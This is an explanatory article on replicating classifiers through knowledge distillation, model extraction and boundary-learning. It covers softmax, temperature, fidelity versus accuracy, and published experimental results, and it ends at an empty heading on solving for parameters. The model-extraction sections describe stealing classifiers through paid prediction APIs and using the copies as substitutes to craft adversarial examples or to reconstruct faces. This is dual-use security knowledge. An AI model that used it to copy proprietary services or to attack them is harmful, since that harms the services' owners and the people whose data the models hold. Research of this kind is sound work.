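# Knowledge distillation, model extraction and boundary-learning as ways to replicate a classifier

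## What counts as a copy of a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Many classifiers are neural networks, and training one to find its parameters (its weights and biases) can take a lot of money and data. Different people may want a second model that behaves like the first. The owner may want a smaller version that runs on a phone, a customer who pays per prediction may want to avoid the fees, and a spammer may want a private replica of a spam filter to test which messages get through. Each starts with a *target model*, the classifier they want to copy, and tries to make a *copy*, a new model that makes the same decisions.

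Knowledge distillation, model extraction and boundary-learning are three ways to replicate a classifier. In *knowledge distillation*, a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, gives for a set of inputs. The same party usually controls both models and wants the student to be smaller.

*Model extraction* rebuilds a classifier from its outputs, without the owner's help. An outsider sends inputs through whatever interface the owner provides, then either trains a copy on the outputs (learning-based extraction) or calculates the target model's parameters from them (direct recovery).

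*Boundary-learning* is a search for the points where the classifier's decision changes. Such a point must lie between two nearby inputs that get different classes, and enough of these points outline the regions it assigns to each class.

The routes are less distinct than their names suggest. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked commercial prediction services in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, and their basic attack was knowledge distillation through the services' public interfaces. Comparing the routes first requires deciding what a copy has to match and how closely.

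### From scores to decisions

Write $x$ for an input, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and $K$ for the number of classes. A neural network classifier first computes $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class, known as *logits*. The *softmax* function converts them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the common factor cancels in the fraction. Someone who sees only the probabilities can therefore work out the differences between the logits, but not the logits themselves.

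A *hard label* names only the most probable class. A *soft label* gives the probability of every class. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) points out that hard labels can hide how much two outputs differ. Outputs of 0.99/0.01 and 0.51/0.49 yield the same label, though the first is nearly certain and the second nearly undecided. Outputs of 0.51/0.49 and 0.49/0.51 are almost identical but yield opposite labels. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. A *query* is one input to the target model together with the model's answer.

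A classifier small enough to check by hand makes this concrete, and all three routes work on it. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes the score

$$s = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1.$$

It answers "positive" when the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The probability it reports for "positive" is the logistic function of the score, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which equals softmax for two classes with logits $s$ and 0. The decision boundary is the straight line $x_2 = 2x_1 - 1$, where the probability is one half. At the input (2, 1) the score is 2, so the answer is "positive" with probability 0.88. An outsider sees inputs and answers but does not know the numbers 2, −1 and −1. Models of this kind are called logistic regressions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) extracted such models from Amazon's prediction service.

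### What the copier gets to see

How much a query gives away depends on what the owner lets through. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, order the possibilities from a bare label up to raw logits. Above all of these sits the position of a developer who distils a model in-house and holds the teacher's weights and training data. For a three-class model with logits 2, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C, the levels look like this:

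| Level of access | What the copier sees |
|---|---|
| Hard label | A |
| Label and score | A, 0.67 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | A 0.67, B 0.24 |
| All probabilities | A 0.67, B 0.24, C 0.09 |
| Logits | A 2, B 1, C 0 |
| Full access | the weights and the training data themselves |

Commercial services have tended to return more than a label. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision probabilities too, and the emotion-recognition services that Liang and colleagues studied in 2023 still gave a confidence score for each expression. Withholding the probabilities slows copying but does not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries with labels alone as with probabilities.

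Most of the extra information seems to be in the probabilities of the top few classes. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with a thousand classes and saw no loss when it returned only its five highest probabilities. On a measure that counts the top five classes, this copy's agreement with the original was 86.7%, compared with 86.4% for a copy trained on all thousand probabilities.

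A copier may know more than the target model's outputs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers by training. They sorted the papers by the outputs the copier sees, the data it holds (from the original distribution down to no real data), and whether the copy shares the target's architecture. This gives 24 combinations, a quarter of which nobody had studied. They argue that two attacks are comparable only within the same combination. This rule is strict but fair, because a copier with the original data and the right architecture has a much easier job than one with neither.

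### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals for copying a classifier. Below, $f(x)$ denotes the probabilities that the target model gives for input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ denotes those of the copy, and $\arg\max$ picks the most probable class.

*Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct class $y$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = y\right]$$

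*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the copy and the target model predict the same class:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\arg\max \hat f(x) = \arg\max f(x)\right]$$

*Functional equivalence* is agreement everywhere:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } x$$

Accuracy measures how often the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity measures how often it agrees with the target model, whether or not the target is correct. Both are measured on inputs drawn from a distribution $D$, whereas functional equivalence requires the copy to match the target on every possible input. A functionally equivalent copy therefore has 100% fidelity on any distribution. Tramèr and colleagues use an older term, "extraction accuracy", for what is now called fidelity.

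As written, functional equivalence requires equal probabilities, but a copier who sees only hard labels can only aim for equal decisions. Two classifiers can make the same decisions with different probabilities. Doubling the score of the two-input classifier, to $4x_1 - 2x_2 - 2$, leaves its sign, and therefore the hard label, unchanged at every input. But the probability at (2, 1) rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The doubled classifier is a perfect copy for someone who only wants the decisions, but a poor one for someone who relies on the confidence values.

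Functional equivalence is also very hard to verify. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with access to all the weights of both. They construct two networks that differ only at inputs encoding the solution to a subset-sum problem (finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total), so finding a disagreement is as hard as solving the problem. When an experiment reports a 100% match, this normally means that the models agreed on every input tested. Tramèr and colleagues typically tested 10,000 random inputs. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, if 10,000 independent draws produce no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence of a match, but the test could still miss a small region where the models disagree.

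### Why identical weights cannot be the goal

A still stricter standard requires the copy to have the same weights as the original. No number of queries can recover those weights exactly for networks that use the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A hidden neuron in such a network takes its inputs $x$, multiplies them by its incoming weights $w$, adds a bias $b$, applies the ReLU and passes the result on through an outgoing weight $a$. Now multiply $w$ and $b$ by any positive number $\lambda$ and divide $a$ by it:

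$$\frac{a}{\lambda}\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda(w\cdot x+b)\bigr) = a\max(0,\ w\cdot x+b)$$

The factor comes out of the maximum and cancels. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3 × 2 = 6 at the input (2, 1). Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives incoming weights 20 and −10, bias −10 and outgoing weight 0.3. The neuron then contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the two versions also match at every other input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that this works for any activation function whose output scales with its input in the same way.

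Reordering the neurons in a layer does not change the function either, as long as each neuron keeps its own weights, because the next layer adds up their contributions and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of only 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ equivalent orderings.

Rescaling and reordering neurons are often the only ways to change a ReLU network's parameters without changing its function. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two wide has a whole region of parameter settings that the function determines up to rescaling and reordering. They also construct networks whose parameters can be changed in other ways without changing the function, even though no neuron is superfluous. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls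 these extra freedoms hidden symmetries.

So each network belongs to a large family of networks with different weights and the same answers. Queries can at best lead to some member of this family, which behaves the same as the original. When researchers report direct recovery of a network's weights, they mean recovery up to these symmetries. The two-input classifier has no such family because it has no hidden neurons, and only one choice of three numbers produces its probabilities.

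### Fidelity depends on the inputs

In most cases, functional equivalence is either infeasible to achieve or impossible to verify, so fidelity is the usual measure of a copy. Fidelity depends on the copy, the target model and the inputs used to compare them, and the choice of inputs can determine the result.

Suppose someone copies the two-input classifier slightly wrongly and gets the score $2x_1 - x_2 - 1.2$. The copy's boundary is parallel to the true one, and the two models disagree only in the strip between them. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, the strip covers 9% of it and fidelity is 91%. Fidelity is 100% if the inputs of interest all have $x_1$ below one half, because both models output "negative" for all of them, and zero if they all lie inside the strip.

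Tramèr and colleagues built this dependence into their measurements by reporting two numbers for every copy:

$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} d\bigl(f(x),\hat f(x)\bigr), \qquad R_{\text{unif}} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U} d\bigl(f(x),\hat f(x)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is 0 if the two models predict the same class and 1 otherwise. $D$ is a test set that resembles the training data, and $U$ is a set of inputs sampled uniformly from the whole input space. The average of $d$ over either set is the rate at which the copy disagrees with the target model, not with the true labels. Subtracting that rate from one gives a fidelity.

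Agreement on test inputs can be higher or lower than agreement on uniform inputs. The researchers copied several decision trees, which classify an input by passing it through a series of tests on its features. Their copy of a tree trained on a survey about steak agreed with the original on 92.45% of test inputs and 86.40% of uniform ones. Their copy of a spam-filtering tree agreed on only 87.20% of test inputs but 100% of uniform ones. The likely reason is that real emails occupy small regions of the input space. A branch that handles many of them may cover almost no volume, so uniform inputs almost never reach it, and a copy without that branch still matches the original on all the uniform inputs tested. The copy of the spam filter disagreed with the original on about one real email in eight, which a test on uniform inputs alone would have missed.

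Neural networks usually show the opposite gap, with copies matching the original more often on ordinary data than on other inputs, because training shapes a network mainly where the data lie. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing and measured a fidelity of 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a classifier change its decision) and 60.2% on uniformly random pixels.

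Which figure matters depends on what the copy is for. A company that wants to replace a paid service cares about the inputs its own customers will send. An attacker who wants a *substitute model*, a copy used to design adversarial examples that will also fool the target model, cares about inputs close to the decision boundary, which may be rare in the test set. Results on random pixels show how far a copy is from functional equivalence, though hardly anyone needs a copy to classify such inputs.

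### A better classifier can be a worse copy

When a copy and the original classifier are both nearly always right, they must also nearly always agree. At lower accuracies, the copy's accuracy is only weak evidence of how closely it matches the original.

On 1,000 inputs, a target model that is 90% accurate gets 100 wrong, and a copy that is 92% accurate gets 80 wrong. If the target also gets those 80 inputs wrong, with the same wrong answers, the two models differ only on the target's other 20 mistakes and agree on 980 inputs. If they never get the same input wrong, they differ on 100 + 80 = 180 inputs and agree on 820. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the general rule: the rate of disagreement lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum (or 100%, if the sum is larger).

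Coincidence alone gets a model most of the way. Goel and colleagues use a formula for how often two models would be both right or both wrong if their mistakes fell independently of each other:

$$0.90 \times 0.92 + 0.10 \times 0.08 = 0.836$$

With two classes, two models that are both wrong on an input give the same answer, so two unrelated models with these accuracies would agree on about 836 of the 1,000 inputs. A fidelity of 84% would therefore not be evidence of copying.

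Another copy might be only 88% accurate, with 120 mistakes that include all 100 of the target model's, with the same wrong answers. It would agree with the target model on 980 inputs, while the 92% copy may agree on as few as 820. In that case, the less accurate classifier is by far the better copy. Even a classifier that is right on all 1,000 inputs would agree with this target model on only 900, because it would correct the 100 mistakes that a faithful copy should repeat.

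Real copies show the same reversal in a milder form. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied an image classifier that was 91.76% accurate on 10,000 test images. One copy, built on a larger architecture, was more accurate than the original, at 92.60%, and had a fidelity of 89.69%. Another, built with the target model's own architecture and more queries, was only 90.27% accurate but had a fidelity of 90.61%. The gap in fidelity is less than one percentage point, and accuracy and fidelity mostly rose together across their experiments. The source of the reversal is clear from the second copy, which reproduced 95% of the target model's correct answers and only 44% of its wrong ones.

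Fidelity and accuracy can diverge more visibly on commercial services. When Liang and colleagues copied Amazon's emotion-recognition service using four sets of face photographs, the set that produced the highest fidelity also produced the lowest accuracy.

By the same arithmetic, two copies of one model that each have a fidelity of 95% may differ from each other on 10% of inputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) looked for such differences by extracting a copy and generating thousands of variants of it, each with a small random share of its neurons switched off. The models predicted from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among the lightly altered variants, which mostly kept a fidelity above 85%, the most deviant contradicted the reference copy on 8 to 10% of people. For between 20% and 74% of people, at least one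 variant gave a different answer. That range probably overstates the problem, because each batch had 5,000 variants and a person was counted if even one of them disagreed. The 8 to 10% is also a worst case, but it describes a single model, which a copier who looked only at fidelity might have ended up with.

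## Knowledge distillation: training a student on a teacher's probabilities

People who distil a classifier usually want an accurate student, and they train it to agree with the teacher only as a way to get one. The method grew out of work on *ensembles*, groups of classifiers that combine their predictions. An ensemble tends to be more accurate than any of its members, but running it takes a lot of computation because every member has to process every input.

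*Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers* (2000) proposed training one neural network to replace a whole ensemble. The method samples artificial inputs that resemble the training data, labels them with the ensemble and trains the network on the labeled data. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil developed the same idea in *Model Compression* (2006). Their networks had about a thousandth as many parameters as the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

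*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) trained shallow networks, which have few layers, to match the logits of a single deep network. The shallow networks were as accurate as some deep models, and more accurate than shallow networks trained directly on the original labels. A shallow network could therefore represent an accurate classifier, even though training on the original labels did not produce it. Researchers still disagree about why a model's outputs would be better training data than the correct answers.

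Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its usual form. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits them with the term "knowledge distillation" and lists several older names, including "model compression" and "mimicking models". Hinton and colleagues wanted models that needed little computation to run. Training can take weeks on many machines, but a speech recogniser with millions of users has to answer quickly. They suspected that researchers had been slow to pursue the idea because they equated a model's knowledge with its weights, which a smaller network cannot copy. If the knowledge is the mapping from inputs to outputs, a network of any architecture can learn it.

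### The distillation loss

The developer trains the teacher, then leaves it fixed. Next they choose a *transfer set*, the inputs the student will train on. These can be the original training inputs or new, unlabeled ones.

Hinton and colleagues added a *temperature* $T$ to the softmax function. If the teacher's logits for an input are $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and the student's are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, their probabilities at temperature $T$ are

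$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. For an input whose correct class is $y$, the student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\right) + \alpha\left(-\log q_y^{(1)}\right).$$

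The sum in the left-hand term is the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Many papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. It differs from the cross-entropy by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so it trains the student in the same way.

The right-hand term is the usual loss for training on correct labels, at temperature 1. The mixing weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the student needs no correct labels, to 1, where it trains on them alone. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the correct labels than on the teacher's probabilities. A small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and the label term makes it err towards the correct answer. This improves accuracy but can reduce fidelity, because it pulls the student away from the teacher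 wherever the teacher is wrong.

The factor $T^2$ keeps the relative weight of the two loss terms roughly constant as the temperature changes, so a developer can try different temperatures without resetting $\alpha$. Without it, raising the temperature would shrink the gradients of the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities (the signals that adjust the student's weights) roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$. At temperature 4 they would be about 16 times smaller, and the label term would dominate. Once trained, the student runs at temperature 1.

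### What a higher temperature adds

A teacher model classifying a photograph of a car might output logits of 5 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot".

| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, $T = 1$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Soft label, $T = 4$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Every photograph of a car has the same hard label, but the soft labels also show that this car looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. At temperature 1 this information has little effect on training, because the two wrong classes together have only about 5% of the probability, compared with 43% at temperature 4.

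Raising the temperature increases the penalty for failing to distinguish truck from carrot. If a student gives "car" the same probability as the teacher at temperature 1 but splits the rest evenly between truck and carrot, its loss at that temperature is only 0.018 above the minimum. At temperature 4, with the factor $T^2$ included, the excess is 0.22, about 13 times as much.

A high temperature matters even more when the teacher is very confident. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 these might be reversed. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at temperature 1 they are too small to affect training. At temperature 20, the probabilities for 2, 3 and 7 in the first example become about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, ignoring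 other classes.

### Very high temperatures amount to matching logits

Ba and Caruana had trained their students on logits directly, by minimising the squared difference between the two models' values. Hinton and colleagues showed that this is what distillation becomes at very high temperatures. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)}\right).$$

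When $T$ is much larger than the logits, every $z_i/T$ is close to zero, and $e^{z_i/T}$ is approximately $1 + z_i/T$. Now shift each model's logits so that they average zero, which changes no probabilities. The denominator of the softmax is then approximately $K$, so $q_i^{(T)} \approx (1 + z_i/T)/K$, and the same holds for the teacher. Substituting both gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)}\right) \approx \frac{1}{KT^2}\,(z_i - v_i).$$

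Up to a constant factor, this is the gradient of $\tfrac12 (z_i - v_i)^2$, half the squared difference between the logits. The expression also explains the factor $T^2$ in the loss.

In the car example, the shifted logits are 2.67, −0.33 and −2.33. At temperature 100 the probabilities are 0.342, 0.332 and 0.326. All three are close to one third, and their deviations from it are almost exactly proportional to the shifted logits.

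The best temperature depends on the student's size. At high temperatures the student has to match even very negative logits, which the teacher's training barely constrained and which may be mostly noise. A large student has enough capacity to learn them, but a small one may waste capacity on them. In tests on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 neurons in each of two hidden layers. With only 30 neurons per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

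### Early results

The digit tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at temperature 20. The teacher's training had included images shifted by up to two pixels, but the student's had not. Hinton and colleagues concluded that the student had learned, through the teacher's probabilities, some of what the teacher learned from the shifted images. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones).

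They also distilled an ensemble of ten speech-recognition networks into one network the same size as each of them. On short slices of speech, the ensemble was 61.1% accurate, the distilled network 60.8%, and a single network trained in the usual way 58.9%. The distilled network needed less computation than the ensemble because it was one network instead of ten.

### Information about similar classes

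Hinton and colleagues attributed these gains to information in the teacher's probabilities about similarities between classes, often called *dark knowledge*. In one experiment, they removed every 3 from the transfer set, and the student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. Most of the errors arose because the student had learned that 3s were extremely rare. When the researchers raised the bias for that class (a constant added to its logit), the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose the size of the increase using the test set, so this figure is a little optimistic. The student could learn about 3s because the soft labels for other digits included a probability for 3, which was higher for an 8 or a 5 that resembled one. A student trained on hard labels could not have learned anything about 3s, because no image would have been labelled 3.

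Dark knowledge could mean either general facts about classes or details about individual images. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026), which studies how to send training labels in as little data as possible, includes a small test that helps to separate the two. It gave every image in a class the same soft label, the average of the teacher's probabilities for that class. This label reflects the fact that cars look more like trucks than like carrots, but contains nothing about a particular car. Neither these average labels nor labels with random variation around the average did better than hard labels. This is a single test in an unusual setting, but it suggests that the useful information is in the differences between images of the same class.

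### Softer labels as protection against overfitting

Soft labels may help mainly because they are less certain than hard labels, rather than because they carry the teacher's knowledge. Training on hard labels pushes a network towards complete certainty, which can encourage overfitting. *Label smoothing* counters this without a teacher by giving the correct class a probability of, for instance, 0.9 and dividing the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other classes. Methods that restrain a model to reduce overfitting are called *regularisation*.

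Yuan and colleagues tested this idea in two ways in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019), using three sets of small photographs. In one test, a poorly trained teacher taught a better student. In the other, a small, weak network taught a large one, reversing the usual roles. If distillation works by passing on knowledge, neither should help much, but *Dynamic Rectification Knowledge Distillation* (2022) reports that both did. Other researchers have seen gains even from teachers whose class similarities were random.

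However, label smoothing and distillation have different effects. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained a teacher with label smoothing on the digit task. Its error rate was 0.59%, better than the 2015 teacher's 0.67%, but its student's was 0.91%, worse than the 2015 student's 0.74%. This suggests that softness isn't all that matters. The student probably did worse because label smoothing trains a network to give every wrong class the same probability, which removes the differences that a student could learn from.

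Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, produced stronger evidence by varying the amount of data. They trained a teacher on a full dataset and then trained pairs of students on a fraction of it. The two students in a pair had the same architecture and settings, but one learned from labels and the other from the teacher. They also trained students with label smoothing. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the results were as follows:

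| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with hard labels | Gain from label smoothing (points) | Gain from distillation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Label smoothing added about half a point of accuracy regardless of the amount of data, whereas distillation added up to 25 points. On the easier CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, smoothing slightly reduced accuracy on all the smaller fractions of the training data, while distillation still added between 3 and 6 points. Regularisation may well explain why poor teachers help a little, but it can't explain most of the improvement from a good teacher.

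### Less noisy labels

A third, statistical account is that a teacher's probabilities can be less noisy than hard labels when an input is ambiguous. Suppose that, of all photographs that look like a certain blurred one, 70% show a car and 30% show a truck. A hard label for this photograph is in effect a single random draw, either "car" or "truck". A teacher that gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 supplies the average of all such draws.

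For two classes, the benefit can be written down exactly. Let $p$ be the true probability of "car", $q$ the student's probability, and $y$ the hard label, which is 1 for "car" and 0 for "truck". In logistic regression, the size of each training step is proportional to the difference between the student's probability and its label. The average squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-y)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

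The term $(q-p)^2$ is the student's actual error, and $p(1-p)$ is noise from the labels. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.6$, the error contributes 0.01 and the noise 0.21. Training on $p$ itself removes the noise. Menon and colleagues gave this account in 2021. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) summarises one of its consequences, which is that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, and this may not be the most accurate teacher. A network can rank the right class first more often than another and still be badly overconfident, because improving accuracy and estimating probabilities are different tasks, as *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out.

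Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) tested that prediction in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*. Their theory implies that a teacher with imperfect probabilities helps only if its errors add less noise to training than hard labels would. They therefore used Bayesian neural networks as teachers, which usually give more realistic probabilities because they average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Across 12 teacher-student combinations on CIFAR-100, students of Bayesian teachers were always more accurate than students of ordinary ones, by up to 4.27 percentage points. In the combination with the largest gain, the Bayesian teacher itself was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one.

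A method that needs less computation, converting an existing network into a Bayesian one, made every teacher slightly less accurate but improved the student in 11 of the 12 combinations. This is good evidence that a teacher's accuracy isn't the most important factor. But trying to improve the teacher's probabilities doesn't always help the student. Training the teacher with a squared-error loss produced worse students in all six combinations where both networks belonged to the same family of architectures, including one where the teacher had become more accurate.

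Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, develop the statistical account furthest. They study generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, with a student that sees only some of the teacher's input features. They prove that training on the teacher's probabilities leads to the same final student as training on hard labels, so on this view distillation does not produce a better model. It makes training faster by reducing random fluctuation, and this advantage grows with the noise in the labels. When they distilled a classifier of small pictures of clothing, the student needed fewer training steps at all three sizes they tried.

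That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the digit experiment, where distillation halved the number of errors even though few MNIST digits are ambiguous and their labels therefore contain little noise. It also seems to conflict with the 25-point gain on CIFAR-100, which is a difference in final accuracy.

### The teacher's larger dataset

Differences in the teacher's data explain much of the conflict. In Xie and colleagues' theorem for a finite dataset, teacher and student learn from the same examples. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, the gain from distillation was largest when the student had between 5% and 30% of the teacher's data. The teacher's probabilities then reflected thousands of images that the student never saw. With equal data, the gain on CIFAR-100 fell to about two points. When the student had more data than the teacher, training on labels eventually overtook distillation.

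The 2015 speech experiments by Hinton and colleagues fit this pattern. A network trained on 3% of the data with hard labels reached 44.5% accuracy and then began to overfit. Using soft labels from a model trained on all the data raised accuracy to 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a network trained on everything. The shifted digits are similar because the teacher had trained on images the student did not have.

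Lanzillotta and colleagues also trained students on six collections of photographs, using teachers that had first learned from a much larger image collection. Distillation beat label training on the five smaller collections, which had between about 1,000 and 8,000 training images. On the largest, 75,750 pictures of food, the distilled student reached 75.1% and the label-trained one 81.8%. The teacher was only 70.8% accurate on the food pictures, and the student had enough labelled examples to do better without the teacher.

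Soft labels are still useful when the teacher has extra data. When Lanzillotta and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with its hard labels, the gains from distillation shrank, especially on small fractions of the data. A full set of probabilities can convey more of what the teacher learned than a single class label.

Linear models show how much more a student can learn from probabilities than from hard labels. Phuong and Lampert, in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021), prove that a linear student copies a linear teacher perfectly once it has at least as many training examples as the inputs have dimensions. The two-input classifier with the score $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ has two weights and a bias, so three examples are enough. At the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it gives "positive" probabilities of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.12. Only one choice of weights and bias produces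 the unrounded probabilities, so a student that minimises the distillation loss on them must learn those values. The hard labels for these inputs are "negative", "positive" and "negative", which don't determine the classifier because infinitely many straight lines separate the points that way.

The dark-knowledge and noisy-label accounts of distillation overlap more than their advocates sometimes suggest. Both rely on the teacher's probabilities for each input, and both imply that a teacher with poor probabilities will be of little use. They differ mainly on whether the student ends up performing better or only reaches the same performance sooner, which seems to depend on whether the teacher has learned from data that the student lacks.

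### Which kinds of distillation an outsider could use

The methods so far use only the outputs of a fully trained teacher. Researchers call this output-based (or response-based) offline distillation, and other kinds need more access to the teacher.

In *feature-based* distillation, the student also learns to reproduce the teacher's hidden layers. If $\phi_t(x)$ and $\phi_s(x)$ are the values that a chosen hidden layer produces in teacher and student, the developer adds a term such as

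$$\left\lVert W\phi_s(x) - \phi_t(x) \right\rVert^2$$

to the loss. The matrix $W$, which training adjusts along with the student, is there because the two layers usually differ in width. Computing this term requires the teacher's internal values for every input, and a prediction service doesn't return those.

In *online* distillation, the teacher and student train at the same time, and sometimes each learns from the other's outputs. This requires controlling the teacher's training, or at least observing it as it happens.

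Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that only distillation that is both output-based and offline can copy a model without its owner's help. This restriction may be less limiting than it seems, at least for images. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that, on images, students trained only on a teacher's outputs developed hidden features closer to the teacher's than students trained on labels did. On text, the output-trained students' features were often less similar to the teacher's than those of label-trained students.

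An outsider can even apply the temperature. The ordinary probabilities $p_i$ fix the logits up to a constant, so they are enough to compute

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

In the car example, taking the fourth root of each unrounded probability and rescaling the results to add up to one gives 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, the same values the outsider would get from the logits.

This works only if the teacher's probabilities are precise enough. If a service rounds them to two decimal places, the one-in-a-million and one-in-a-billion probabilities for the handwritten 2 both become zero, and changing the temperature cannot recover the difference.

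## Model extraction: rebuilding a classifier from its answers

Distilling a classifier through a public interface, without its owner's help, is one form of model extraction. The person making the copy, called the attacker, sees only the target model's answers but can send inputs that no ordinary customer would, and direct recovery depends on being able to do so.

An attacker can make only a limited number of queries, usually because of their price. In 2016, Amazon charged $0.10 for 1,000 predictions, and predictions from models sold through Google cost at least $0.50 per 1,000. Researchers therefore judge an attack by how many queries it needs and how close a copy it produces. Some attackers learn more by measuring the power use or electromagnetic emissions of the computer that runs the model, but most customers of an online service cannot do this.

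### Theft and reconnaissance

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for extraction. One is theft. A thief wants an accurate classifier without paying for its development or its predictions, and would be happy with a copy that corrected some of the target model's mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of queries needed to extract a simple model depends on how many parameters it has, not on how much data it was trained on. A customer could have a service train a model on millions of records, extract it after a few dozen predictions, and never pay for another prediction.

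The other motive is reconnaissance, or preparation for a further attack. The attacker can inspect the copy's weights and query it for free, which helps them develop an attack on the original. This requires fidelity, because an attack designed on the copy may fail where the two models differ.

Tramèr and colleagues showed the advantage with a classifier that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable picture of a person by repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the probability the classifier assigned to that person. The attack needed about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. The researchers instead extracted the classifier with 41,216 queries and ran the attack on their copy. The reconstructed faces were visually indistinguishable from those obtained with the original model.

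### Solving for the parameters

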